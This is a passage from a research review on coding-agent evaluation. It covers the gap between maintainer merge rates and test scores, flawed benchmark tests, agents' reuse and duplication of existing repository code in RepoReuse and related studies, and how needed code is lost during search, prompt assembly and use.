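Even thorough tests mostly check what code does when it runs. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, also care about how the code is written. In one of two comparisons of these standards by the evaluation organisation METR, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a small set of issues. METR's staff then read some of the pull requests and also looked for missing documentation, formatting problems and code that would be hard to maintain. They concluded that the test scores overestimated what the agent could do.

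In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models and 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human patches. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% became a score of 50%. On this scale, the models' merge scores were about 24 points below their test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

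Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate hardly changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. GPT-5 did clearly worse on quality than the Claude models. Some of the quality complaints were about breaking the project's conventions, including its written contribution rules. Tests seldom detect this, or duplicated helper functions.

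METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after review. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, and this request favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

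More recent results come from FrontierCode, a benchmark with criteria written by maintainers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks, according to a company blog (Hyrax, 2026). Those tasks differ too much from METR's to show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

The 68% figure also means that current maintainers would have sent back about a third of these patches, even though the projects had already accepted them. Standards may have changed since, but some of what reviewers expect evidently depends on who reviews the patch, and a model could not predict that part however much of the repository it read.

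### When the tests are at fault

Hidden tests sometimes enforce requirements that appear in neither the description nor the project, and it is unfair to blame a model for missing them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

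In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task, from the code checker pylint, is to show Python's type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name introduced in the reference patch and absent from the issue. A solution that draws the diagrams correctly but uses a different function name fails before any test runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the description didn't mention. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod`, but the benchmark's description included only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

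A model can also pass an unfair test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it got the parameter from training data about a later version of Django, so its success is no evidence that it could infer such requirements from a project.

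OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human oversight found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. Some tests rejected valid solutions, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed.

OpenAI has an interest in finding fault with these tests because its own models are scored on them, but anyone can check the examples. The audits can't establish how common unfair tests are in benchmarks generally. The first audit covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. METR looked for valid patches among those the tests had rejected and found them in only 1 of 27 issues. That sample is small, and METR's standard was whether a maintainer would merge the patch,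 so a patch that worked but was badly written would not have counted as valid.

Stricter tests are therefore not always better. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how many faulty patches a test suite catches and how many valid ones it accepts. They cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' patches.

### Which expectations can a model recover?

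When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, its reviewing agents had access to each task's repository, so they could separate ambiguity that nearby code and conventions could resolve from "true underspecification". More generally, an expectation is recoverable if something in the description or the project would lead a competent developer who has not seen the hidden tests or the reference solution to that behaviour instead of another reasonable one. Anyone who faults the model should be able to point to the line of code, existing test or document that it should have followed.

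| Expectation | What the model could have consulted | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| `"Hello World"` comes back unchanged | The definition of camel case in `is_camel_case` | Yes |
| Django's session encoder matches its decoder | `_legacy_decode` and an existing test | Yes |
| Django converts a database password to text before passing it on | Python's rule that such settings must be text, but nothing in the issue about other kinds of password | Arguable |
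| A Matplotlib figure keeps its canvas after saving and reloading | Nothing decisive in the issue or the repository | No |
| The new pylint function has the name `get_annotation` | Nothing | No |

The password example comes from Yu and colleagues, who found 25 accepted patches without the conversion and counted them all as wrong. One could object that the original test used only text passwords and that nothing in the issue suggested any other kind.

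The Matplotlib case is one of the 51 that Wang, Pradel and Liu left undecided. Saving a figure caused a crash because the canvas, the object the figure is drawn on, can't be saved. The agent's patch discarded the canvas and left it empty after reloading, which is a common way to handle the problem. The developers' patch kept the canvas accessible. Either patch would resolve the crash, and the researchers found no explicit requirement that favoured either.

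The criterion doesn't require an expectation to be sensible. The project's treatment of `Area51Map` looks like an oversight, but a model can recover the pattern behind it from the prompt. A good contributor might well question the behaviour, but shouldn't change it without telling anyone.

Supplying every dependency lets a model recover most of the project's intent, but not all of it. The model can meet an expectation that its context doesn't show, as when it calls `is_camel_case` after seeing only the signature. But it can't recover a quirk that existed only in the original body of the function it has to write, even though RepoExec's expected values would include that quirk.

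The repository also shows only some of what reviewers expect. Neighbouring files show how a project names its functions or reports its errors, but not that one maintainer prefers shorter functions than another.

None of these studies sorted its failures by this criterion, so the share that comes from ignoring the project is unknown. It may not be large, because Wang, Pradel and Liu left 51 patches undecided, two thirds of those they read, after searching both the issue and the repository for an answer in each case.

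## Do coding agents reuse code that the project already has?

A coding agent usually has to find the dependencies before it can use them, in a repository where most functions are unrelated to its task, whereas a model in RepoExec is given them in its prompt.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when a project already has code they could reuse. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, appeared in September 2026. RepoReuse also tests whether an agent builds on code that it wrote itself a few tasks earlier, which single-task benchmarks can't do.

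### Five tasks in a row

RepoReuse has 75 chains of tasks, each five turns long, in five mature Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. In each turn, the agent receives a request for three new functions and writes them in a new file inside the library. The file stays there whether or not it passes the tests, so by turn 5 the repository should hold twelve of the agent's earlier functions. Each turn starts a fresh session, so the agent knows about previous turns only what it finds in the files or the request.

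The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks. It received a map of which functions in the library call which, followed it from one internal function to the next, and collected a few that could plausibly be used together in one task. It then wrote the request, the tests and a reference solution that had to call the collected functions. From turn 2, the reference solution also had to call functions from earlier turns. On average, a reference solution called 1.9 functions from the library and 2.4 from earlier in the chain.

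The request describes the desired behaviour but never names the library functions to be reused, because an agent could otherwise find them with a simple text search. From turn 2, however, the request lists the name, inputs, output and behaviour of each function the agent wrote in earlier turns and encourages the agent to reuse them. The general instructions also tell the agent to find existing modules and reuse them "where it makes sense".

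### Reuse, recall and duplicated logic

Let $T$ be the set of existing functions that the reference solution calls in a given turn. Ma and colleagues calculate two shares of this set, separately for library functions and for the agent's own:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{|\{f \in T : \text{the new code calls } f\}|}{|T|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{f \in T : \text{the agent read } f \text{ this turn}\}|}{|T|}$$

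The reuse rate resembles DIR but counts only actual calls, so mentioning a name is not enough. Recall counts a function as read if the agent opens even one line of its body.

Another test checks for rewritten logic. It counts a function as duplicated if the new code doesn't call that function but calls at least 80% of the functions it calls, excluding Python's built-in functions. The test skips any function that calls fewer than three others. Once a chain contains a duplicate, the chain counts as duplicated in every later turn.

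Suppose the reference solution calls two library functions, A and B, and two of the agent's earlier functions, C and D:

| Function | Origin | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | library | yes | yes |
| B | library | no | no |
| C | agent's own | yes | yes |
| D | agent's own | yes | no |

The reuse rate is 1/2 for both groups. Recall is 1/2 for the library functions and 2/2 for the agent's own. If D calls five other functions and the new code calls four of them directly, the overlap is exactly 80% and D counts as duplicated. If the new code calls only three of them, D does not count as duplicated.

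This test misses many small copies. The `is_camel_case` check from the earlier example calls too few functions to qualify, so an agent could rewrite it in every file without affecting the score. The test can also wrongly flag two functions that use the same building blocks for different purposes.

### Results for four models in two harnesses

Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 turns. In mini-SWE-agent the model can only issue shell commands, while OpenCode gives it separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. "Turns solved" is the share of turns in which the code passed every test. All figures are percentages.

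| Harness | Model | Library reuse | Own reuse | Library recall | Turns solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8 | 84.2 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.8 | 71.1 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.3 | 55.3 | 71.7 | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9 | 67.7 | 36.2 | 27.7 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7 | 86.4 | 61.4 | 72.3 |
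| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6 | 67.0 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 | 56.1 | 73.7 | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5 | 67.8 | 35.1 | 30.4 |

Even the best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode, missed 24.3% of the library functions and 13.6% of its own. Qwen3.7-plus missed about half of the library functions in both harnesses. The model mattered more than the harness, which changed library reuse by at most 7 percentage points.

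The table omits recall of the agents' own functions because it was at least 98.9% in every case. The agents read almost all of their earlier code but did not call 14% to 33% of the relevant functions.

The models that reused more code also solved more turns. As with DIR, a stronger model may be better at both. Reuse also helps code pass the tests, because the expected values come from a solution that calls the library functions, and code that calls the same functions will match any peculiarities in their output.

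### What changed over five turns

The next table averages the eight combinations of model and harness.

| Measure (%) | First turn measured | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library recall | 83.6 | 35.4 |
| Library reuse | 64.5 | 61.2 |
| Own reuse (from turn 2) | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Chains with duplicated logic | 13.8 | 50.8 |

Library recall fell by more than half, but library reuse fell by only about three points. In turn 5 the agents must therefore have called at least a quarter of the relevant library functions without opening their source in that turn. Ma and colleagues think the agents copied these calls from their own earlier files. Copying is risky because GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to write tasks that depend on conventions visible only in the source, such as the order of a list of coefficients. But Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed over the turns, so copying apparently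 did little harm here.

Some of the fall in own reuse would have happened even if the agents' willingness to reuse code had stayed the same, because the list of earlier functions grows from three in turn 2 to twelve in turn 5. An agent that called every function on the list in turn 2 would get a perfect score, but by turn 5 it has to pick the right two or three out of twelve. This makes it harder to tell how much of the fall reflects a weakness in the agents' disposition to build on existing code, which is how Ma and colleagues interpret it, since the agents had read nearly all of that code.

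The number of chains containing a duplicate can never go down, so its rise doesn't show that agents become more prone to duplication as a project grows. If every turn had an independent 13.8% chance of producing a duplicate, 52% of chains would contain one after five turns, which is almost exactly what happened. The data show duplicates accumulating at a steady rate, which still harms the project because each copy stays in the code.

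In turn 4 of one seaborn chain, for example, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from a column of numbers. Turn 5 asked for summaries of the centred values in each category, and the request listed the turn-4 function. The agent read the function's full source, then wrote the number conversion, grouping and centring again. Its 262-line file passed all ten tests. The reference solution called the earlier function and took 68 lines.

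### Does it help to tell the agent what it has written?

The agents in the main experiment had a list of their earlier functions. Ma and colleagues tested how much this list mattered by running Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode with three versions of the request. One had no note about earlier turns, one had the usual list of interfaces (names, inputs, outputs and behaviour), and one contained the complete source of every earlier file. The earlier files were in the repository in all three cases.

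| Note in the request | Own reuse | Library recall | Turns solved | Duplicated chains by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 55.5 | 30.4 | 89.3 |
| List of interfaces | 67.8 | 35.1 | 30.4 | 69.3 |
| Full source | 29.2 | 38.5 | 27.7 | 94.7 |

The list more than doubled own reuse. Providing the full source did no better than providing no note, even though the source contains everything needed to call the functions. Ma and colleagues conclude that a compact overview of the existing code is more useful to an agent than the code itself.

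The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the notes also differ in their instructions. All three versions included general advice to reuse existing modules, but, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, only the interface list came with explicit encouragement to reuse the functions. That more specific hint could well account for much of the gap. The interface note also begins with the statement that the repository "already contains" the modules, while the source note lists them as files submitted in earlier rounds, with their length in bytes. An agent could read the source note as a record of past work rather than as code it can import. Adding the same encouragement to the source note would have helped to separate these explanations.

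The list also had a drawback. With no note, the agent opened 27.7 files per turn and reused 58.9% of the relevant library functions. With the list, it opened 13.5 files per turn and reused 50.5%. It seems to have treated the list as a substitute for looking through the files.

### How far the RepoReuse results reach

The evidence comes from only five libraries, all mature projects in one language. Ma and colleagues describe the work as still in progress. None of the four models is among the strongest available in December 2026. The gap between DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and Qwen3.7-plus is wide enough that a better model might miss far fewer functions. The memory experiment used only Qwen3.7-plus, which had the lowest library reuse.

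Like DIR, the reuse rate gives no credit for good solutions that call different functions than the reference solutions do. RepoExec's reference solutions at least came from the projects' developers, whereas these were written by a language model told to call particular functions. The agent also could not change existing files. Programmers often generalise a helper slightly when it does almost what they need, and then call it, but the agent had to either use the helper as it was or write something new.

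Ma and colleagues deleted the library's own tests and version history so that agents couldn't look up the answers. Developers often learn how to use an internal function from its tests, so deleting the tests probably made reuse harder than in an ordinary project.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reuse in small C++ repositories written for the purpose. Each repository has hidden tests for behaviour and a separate check of the code's structure. In one task, the repository already has a pipeline that reads and validates search filters, and the agent has to accept filters in a new short form, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The structure check looks for signs that the new code converts numbers or classifies errors itself instead of passing the filter to the pipeline.

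Three of the 21 tasks are mainly about reuse. Of the 23 combinations of model and setup, 22 passed one of these tasks and none passed the other two, including the filter task. The overall pass rate of 31.9% on the three tasks therefore reflects their difference in difficulty more than any general level of ability. It also includes solutions that failed the ordinary tests, and the paper's text and summary table give different counts of these. Across all 21 tasks, 13.3% of the results passed the tests but failed the structure check.

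*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents start from an empty folder instead of an existing project and extend their own program in three to eight steps, with a fresh session for each step. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. Its closest measure to duplication is verbosity, the share of lines that either repeat the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

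Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs. Nearly all of the growth came from repetition. Structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of the wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that used a standard Python tool to read command-line options. By the eighth step, the function had 240 lines and handled seven options by hand, each with the same pair of branches, and the agent had never moved the repeated code into a helper.

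Orlanski and colleagues then measured verbosity in 473 Python repositories by human developers. The average was 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the agents' programs, and only 18 of the repositories were above the agents' average. Verbosity also grew far more slowly over the human projects' histories, but this comparison is less certain because a step in the benchmark and the gap between two sampled commits (saved changes) are different amounts of work.

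The agents also had little reason to write tidy code. The standard prompt stated that they only needed to write a program that solves the specification. Their code was less repetitive when a different prompt listed the habits to avoid. Verbosity fell by about a third for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 and by somewhat less for GPT-5.4. In most cases the code still got worse from step to step, and the share of steps solved dropped by 2.4 percentage points on average.

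### Duplication in real pull requests

Benchmarks leave out the people who direct agents and review their work. Four studies from 2026 looked at pull requests in real projects, and their results vary much more than the benchmark results.

The clearest sign of duplication comes from *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026), which examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project with many contributions from agents. The researchers used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar meanings had similar lists. For each pull request, they recorded the highest similarity between any new function and any existing one. This score averaged 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for humans, where 1 means identical lists.

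That is almost double, but a new function may resemble its neighbours without duplicating them, because it follows the project's conventions. Taking the closest match also gives a pull request with ten new functions ten chances at a high score, and Huang and colleagues don't adjust for this. The result covers only one project.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied whole repositories before and after they adopted agents, and compared them with similar repositories that did not. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, the density of duplicated lines rose by 7.9%. In 117 projects that had already used AI-assisted editors, it fell by 0.9%. Neither change was statistically significant, and Agarwal and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent". Code complexity rose by 35% and 43% in the two groups, respectively.

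This is evidence against a large increase in copied code, but the estimate for the first group is imprecise enough to be compatible with a rise of about 17%. A count of duplicated lines will also probably miss a function that does the same job but is written differently, which Huang and colleagues expect to be the usual kind of duplicate from a language model.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing code outside the change. Such names appeared in 6.5% of the comments, and more often in larger repositories. One reviewer, for example, pointed an agent to a function that the project more commonly used for the same purpose. Comments on human pull requests showed a similar pattern, with no robust difference between the two. If agents overlooked existing code far more often than people do, reviewers might be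 expected to point it out more often on agents' pull requests.

These comments are an indirect measure, because some are about conventions or file placement, and reviewers can only mention duplicates they notice. Many of the agents' pull requests also came from the accounts of developers who know the project well and may have steered the agent towards the right code beforehand.

Agents' changes also don't seem to cause unusual trouble soon after they are merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for three other agents were close to the human rate. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per changed line than human changes did. However, the study didn't measure duplication, and 90 days is a short time for two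 copies of a function to diverge and cause a bug.

The field studies mostly cover agents from 2025, so they can't establish how the models in RepoReuse behave in practice. People may also give agents small, well-defined jobs with little to reuse, and may reject or fix the worst duplication before merging the code.

### When new code is the better choice

A low reuse rate isn't always a fault. *“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful* (Kapser and Godfrey, 2008) found that developers often copy code for good reasons. For example, they may try out new features in a copy of a subsystem, then move the successful ones back once they are stable. *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (Godfrey and Kapser, 2021) recommends judging each copy by the developer's intent, how risky it is and what could reduce the risk.

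Reuse generally makes sense when a future change to one piece of code should also apply to the other. This is true of `is_camel_case`, so a private copy is a mistake. Two functions that look alike but serve unrelated features may be better kept separate, because sharing code would force them to change together. For a one-line check, calling a distant internal module can be more trouble than it saves.

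The seaborn example is less clear-cut than the line counts suggest. The earlier function, `center_within_groups`, returns its table as rows of plain values, which a caller has to take apart before calculating anything. Subtracting an average takes only one line with the data library that seaborn uses, so a programmer could reasonably have done it directly. Rewriting the conversion and grouping as well is much harder to justify, because the reference solution shows that calling the function was practical.

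Ma and colleagues didn't separate reasonable omissions from unreasonable ones, so the share of library functions that the agent should have called but didn't is at most 24.3% for the best combination, and could be much lower.

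## Do models fail to find the relevant code, or fail to use it?

The agents in RepoReuse had read nearly all of the functions they wrote earlier but still did not call some of the relevant ones, a problem no search tool can fix. In other settings, the model may never receive the code it needs.

### Three stages of loss

Code that the model needs can drop out at three stages:

- Search: the retrieval method or the agent never selects the code.
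- Prompt assembly: the search selects the code, but the software that builds the prompt cuts it to stay within a length limit.
- Use: the code reaches the model, and the model leaves it out of the answer or applies it wrongly.

In the formula from Le-Anh and colleagues, $C = G(P \oplus R(P, K))$, $R$ is search, $\oplus$ is assembly and $G$ is use. `camel_case_to_snake` could also go wrong during assembly, if the search finds `validation.py` but the length limit removes the part that contains `is_camel_case`.

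Giving the model the right code directly, as RepoExec does, shows which failures come from search or assembly, because those disappear. The remaining failures occur because the model doesn't use the code it was given, or are unrelated to context, as with ordinary logic errors.

The experiment is harder to set up for bug fixes because someone first has to decide which code is relevant. The names in the reference solution aren't enough, because a programmer fixing a bug also reads a good deal of code that the patch doesn't refer to.

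### Giving a repair agent the right code

In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on 848 real issues from 203 repositories. For each issue, they had at least two runs in which a strong model fixed the problem. To define the needed code, they took the lines that all the runs had read, used a language model to add back a few others that seemed essential, and checked the result by hand. This reference context averages 1,578 lines per issue, in repositories that average about 180,000 lines.

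Each search tool then picked five regions of code for an issue. The same repair agent, GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent, had to fix the issue with access to only those regions of the repository.

| Source of the code shown to the repair agent | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Reference context | 59.7 |
| CoSIL, an agent built to locate relevant code | 59.3 |
| Codex | 50.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 50.0 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 48.0 |
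| TF-IDF, a word-matching method | 26.0 |
| BM25, another word-matching method | 12.7 |
| Random regions | 4.7 |

Replacing the context BM25 selected with the reference context raised the solve rate by 47 percentage points, so poor search was the main obstacle with BM25. Replacing the context Codex selected raised it by only 9.4 points. Even with the reference context, 40.3% of the issues remained unsolved.

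That 40.3% overstates how often the model failed to use the context it was given. Strong agents had solved all of these issues at least twice, but they could read the whole repository, while the repair agent couldn't look up another file if its approach required one. The lines that several successful runs have in common may also not be enough for any single fix. CoSIL's result nearly matches that of the reference context, which suggests that other selections of code can work just as well.

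A news summary, gentic.news' *SWE-Explore*, reports that Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands usually found the right file but covered only 14% to 19% of the critical lines. The tools could return only five regions, though, and the repair agent still solved about four fifths as many issues with the regions from these three as it did with the full reference context. Many of the missing lines were probably useful background that the fix didn't depend on.

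It is less clear whether irrelevant code in the selection does harm. Across the search tools, the solve rate correlated more strongly with precision, the share of returned lines that were relevant (0.95), than with recall, the share of needed lines that the tool returned (0.62). But the rank correlation was slightly higher for recall (0.80) than for precision (0.74).

All of these issues come from public repositories, which the models may know from training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested how much this familiarity matters by rewriting the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing how they behave. Pass@1 fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents also took more actions, and over 80% of the extra ones went into exploring and locating code rather than editing or testing. Part of the drop may have come from the rewritten code being harder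 to read, rather than less familiar. Still, search in a private project is probably harder than these benchmarks suggest.

### What agents read and what they list

*ContextBench* (February 2026) is a benchmark that tracks which code an agent reads over a whole run. It covers 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Experienced developers labelled the code needed for each issue. They started from the reference patch and traced outwards to the functions and classes that the changed lines call, the classes they inherit from, and the code that passes data to them.

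GPT-5 then received only the labelled code and had five attempts to fix the issue. If one attempt passed the tests, a second annotator removed anything redundant. If none did, two more annotators labelled the issue independently, and all three agreed on a final version. For 82 issues with more than one working patch, labels from the different patches overlapped by 95% on average. But those patches were equivalent in behaviour, and a fix that took a different approach might need different code.

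Just before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the files and line ranges the patch was based on. Recall is the percentage of needed lines that the agent listed, and precision is the percentage of listed lines that were needed. The figures below come from a subset of 500 issues.

| Harness | Model | Recall | Precision | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
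| Agentless | GPT-5 | 46.1 | 31.8 | 45.2 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 47.2 | 20.3 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | GPT-5 | 58.4 | 19.5 | 51.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 53.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 52.9 | 36.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Devstral 2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 40.2 |

The more elaborate harnesses did no better at this than the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. The agents did better at finding the right files, with recall between 59% and 73%.

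An agent can also find the right class but miss the lines it needs. In one issue, Requests, a library for fetching web pages, sent the text "None" when a user tried to switch off a header. The Prometheus agent read two methods of the class that stores the headers but not its constructor, which creates new objects. The agent's patch passed the constructor a kind of input it doesn't accept, and 26 tests failed.

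*ContextBench* measures how much of the needed code that an agent opened is missing from its final list. GPT-5 dropped 17.9% of the needed code it had opened, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.1% and Devstral 2 43.5%. The paper interprets this as code that the agents found but failed to use.

The list is self-reported, though, so an agent may omit a function it called or include one that had no influence on the patch. Gemini and Devstral had both the highest precision and the largest drops, as would be expected if they wrote shorter lists. The instructions also differed, since agents had to list the code they had "used to generate the patch" in mini-SWE-agent but every line range they had examined in SWE-agent.

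Dividing recall by the share kept gives a rough estimate of how much of the needed code each model saw in mini-SWE-agent, assuming the drop applies to lines. The results are 74% for GPT-5, 73% for Claude, 72% for Devstral and 55% for Gemini. On this estimate, GPT-5 and Claude never opened about a quarter of the needed lines and left another 13% or 14% off their lists, so more of their loss came from search. Devstral left slightly more needed lines off its list than it failed to open.

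Reading the patch gives firmer evidence than the list. In one Django issue, the framework ignored the time zone set for an individual database. The OpenHands agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code. It saw folders for SQLite and Oracle but never opened the matching code there, and it fixed only MySQL even though it had reproduced the bug in SQLite. The agent had also opened the class on which all the database code builds, but it read the raw setting instead of using Django's standard property for the time zone, `connection.timezone_name`. So a single run can fail both to find relevant code and to use code it has found, and a pass rate would record only one failed issue.

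### Code cut during prompt assembly

Studies of agents mostly skip the assembly stage, because an agent opens files itself. Systems with a separate retrieval step have to fit the results into a prompt. *VITAL-RAG* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost at this stage, before any model reads the prompt.

One study used 16,490 Java and Python tasks from RepoBench, a benchmark that labels which code from another file each task needs. The search picked five pieces of code, and the assembly step fitted them into 4,096 tokens, with at most 1,024 for each piece. The search missed the needed code in 35.84% of tasks. It found the code in the other 64.16%, but assembly damaged or removed it in 24.57% of all tasks, leaving it complete in only 39.59%.

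Lu and colleagues blame repetition. A search can return a function's signature, its body and a line that calls it as three separate results, which take space from other code. Their figures support this only in part. When they kept one result per function, the needed code survived intact in 39.47% of tasks instead of 25.08%. Much of that gain came from the needed code reaching the top five results more often, in 64.10% of tasks instead of 46.56%. When it did reach the top five, it still failed to survive intact 38% of the time, compared with 46% before.

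The remaining loss probably came mainly from how the software trimmed each piece of code. Lack of room doesn't seem to explain it, since the assembled code averaged only 2,720 tokens, well under the limit. Lu and colleagues' own method, which trims each piece around the part that best matches the task, preserved the needed code in 63.67% of tasks with the same limits and shorter prompts.

A trimmed function can still be useful, as the signature-only prompts in RepoExec showed. So although 24.57% of tasks were missing some needed text, it is unknown how many of them would have ended in wrong code as a result. Many current models also accept inputs at least thirty times as long as this limit.

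### How much does related code help?

If the only problem were finding and assembling the related code, models that received it would make few mistakes. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) provides a relevant comparison, using 1,891 functions in five programming languages. In one condition, the model wrote a single function from its signature and a description. In the other, it wrote the whole file, and the researchers extracted the same function and tested it in the original project.

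| Model | Function alone (% correct) | Function written as part of its file (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2 | 51.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to related code in the same file. But they had removed the bodies of the file's main functions, so the model saw the file's outline and descriptions of those functions, then wrote the bodies itself. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing the project's interfaces from the effect of working on several connected functions at once. It also can't show how well a model uses finished code that someone else wrote.

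A separate test on 150 whole files compared the same two models with and without an agent's access to the repository. GPT-5.4 completed 55.3% of the files correctly from a prompt alone and 76.7% as an agent in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 57.3% correctly from a prompt alone and 56.7% in Claude Code.

Claude Code produced no code to test for 20 of the 150 files because it crashed or ran past the ten-minute limit, so part of its poor result had nothing to do with context. Without those files, its success rate would be about 65%, but the comparison would be unfair if they were the hardest ones. In other failures, Claude Code had access to the repository but still confused the types of inputs, called methods that don't exist, and misread what the project's functions return. Codex's gain isn't purely due to context either, because agents also have tools that may help them find and correct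 mistakes.

### Right answers that become wrong

Extra context can also make an answer worse. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models that had to write the next line of a file. The models did 3,000 Java tasks from RepoBench twice, first with only the current file and then with code from other files as well.

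CodeLlama-7B got 290 lines right with the current file and 374 with the added code, a net gain of 84. Behind that figure are two larger ones, because the model gained 227 correct answers and lost 143:

$$290 - 143 + 227 = 374$$

| | Right with the added code | Wrong with the added code |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the current file only | 147 | 143 |
| Wrong with the current file only | 227 | 2,483 |

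The model lost almost half of the answers it had previously got right. The net score doesn't show this because each loss is offset by a gain on another task. For a developer, an improvement to one line doesn't make up for breaking another. The net score also doesn't show how much better the model could do. If it had kept its 290 correct answers and added the 227 new ones, it would have had 517.

| Model and language | Right with current file | Lost | Gained | Right with added code | Share of right answers lost |
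|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, Java | 290 | 143 | 227 | 374 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, Java | 541 | 150 | 410 | 801 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Java | 631 | 128 | 301 | 804 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Java | 844 | 99 | 307 | 1,052 | 12% |
| StarCoder2-7B, Python | 55 | 30 | 29 | 54 | 55% |

StarCoder2's score hardly changed when the code was added, even though more than half of its correct answers became wrong. All the models in the table are old. Current models may suffer less from this problem, since in the Java results the model that did best with the current file alone also lost the smallest share of its correct answers.

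In a third of the tasks, the missing line needs nothing from any other file, so the added code is unlikely to help and may distract. However, some losses may not be errors, because Dai and colleagues counted a line as correct only if it matched the original exactly, and a differently worded line might have worked as well. The comparison also lacks a control with harmless filler text. Almost any change to a prompt will alter some answers, so the 143 losses may partly reflect the model's sensitivity to any change in the prompt rather than misleading code.

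Newer models can also do worse with added context. In PolyCodeEval, DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote 50.7% of the functions correctly from a description alone, but only 36.7% when it was also given code selected by the retrieval method AlignCoder. About nine tenths of the decline came from JavaScript, where the share of functions that built successfully fell from 98.3% to 16.7%. A drop that large looks more like a technical fault in applying AlignCoder to JavaScript than the effect of irrelevant code distracting the model.

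### Which stage matters most?

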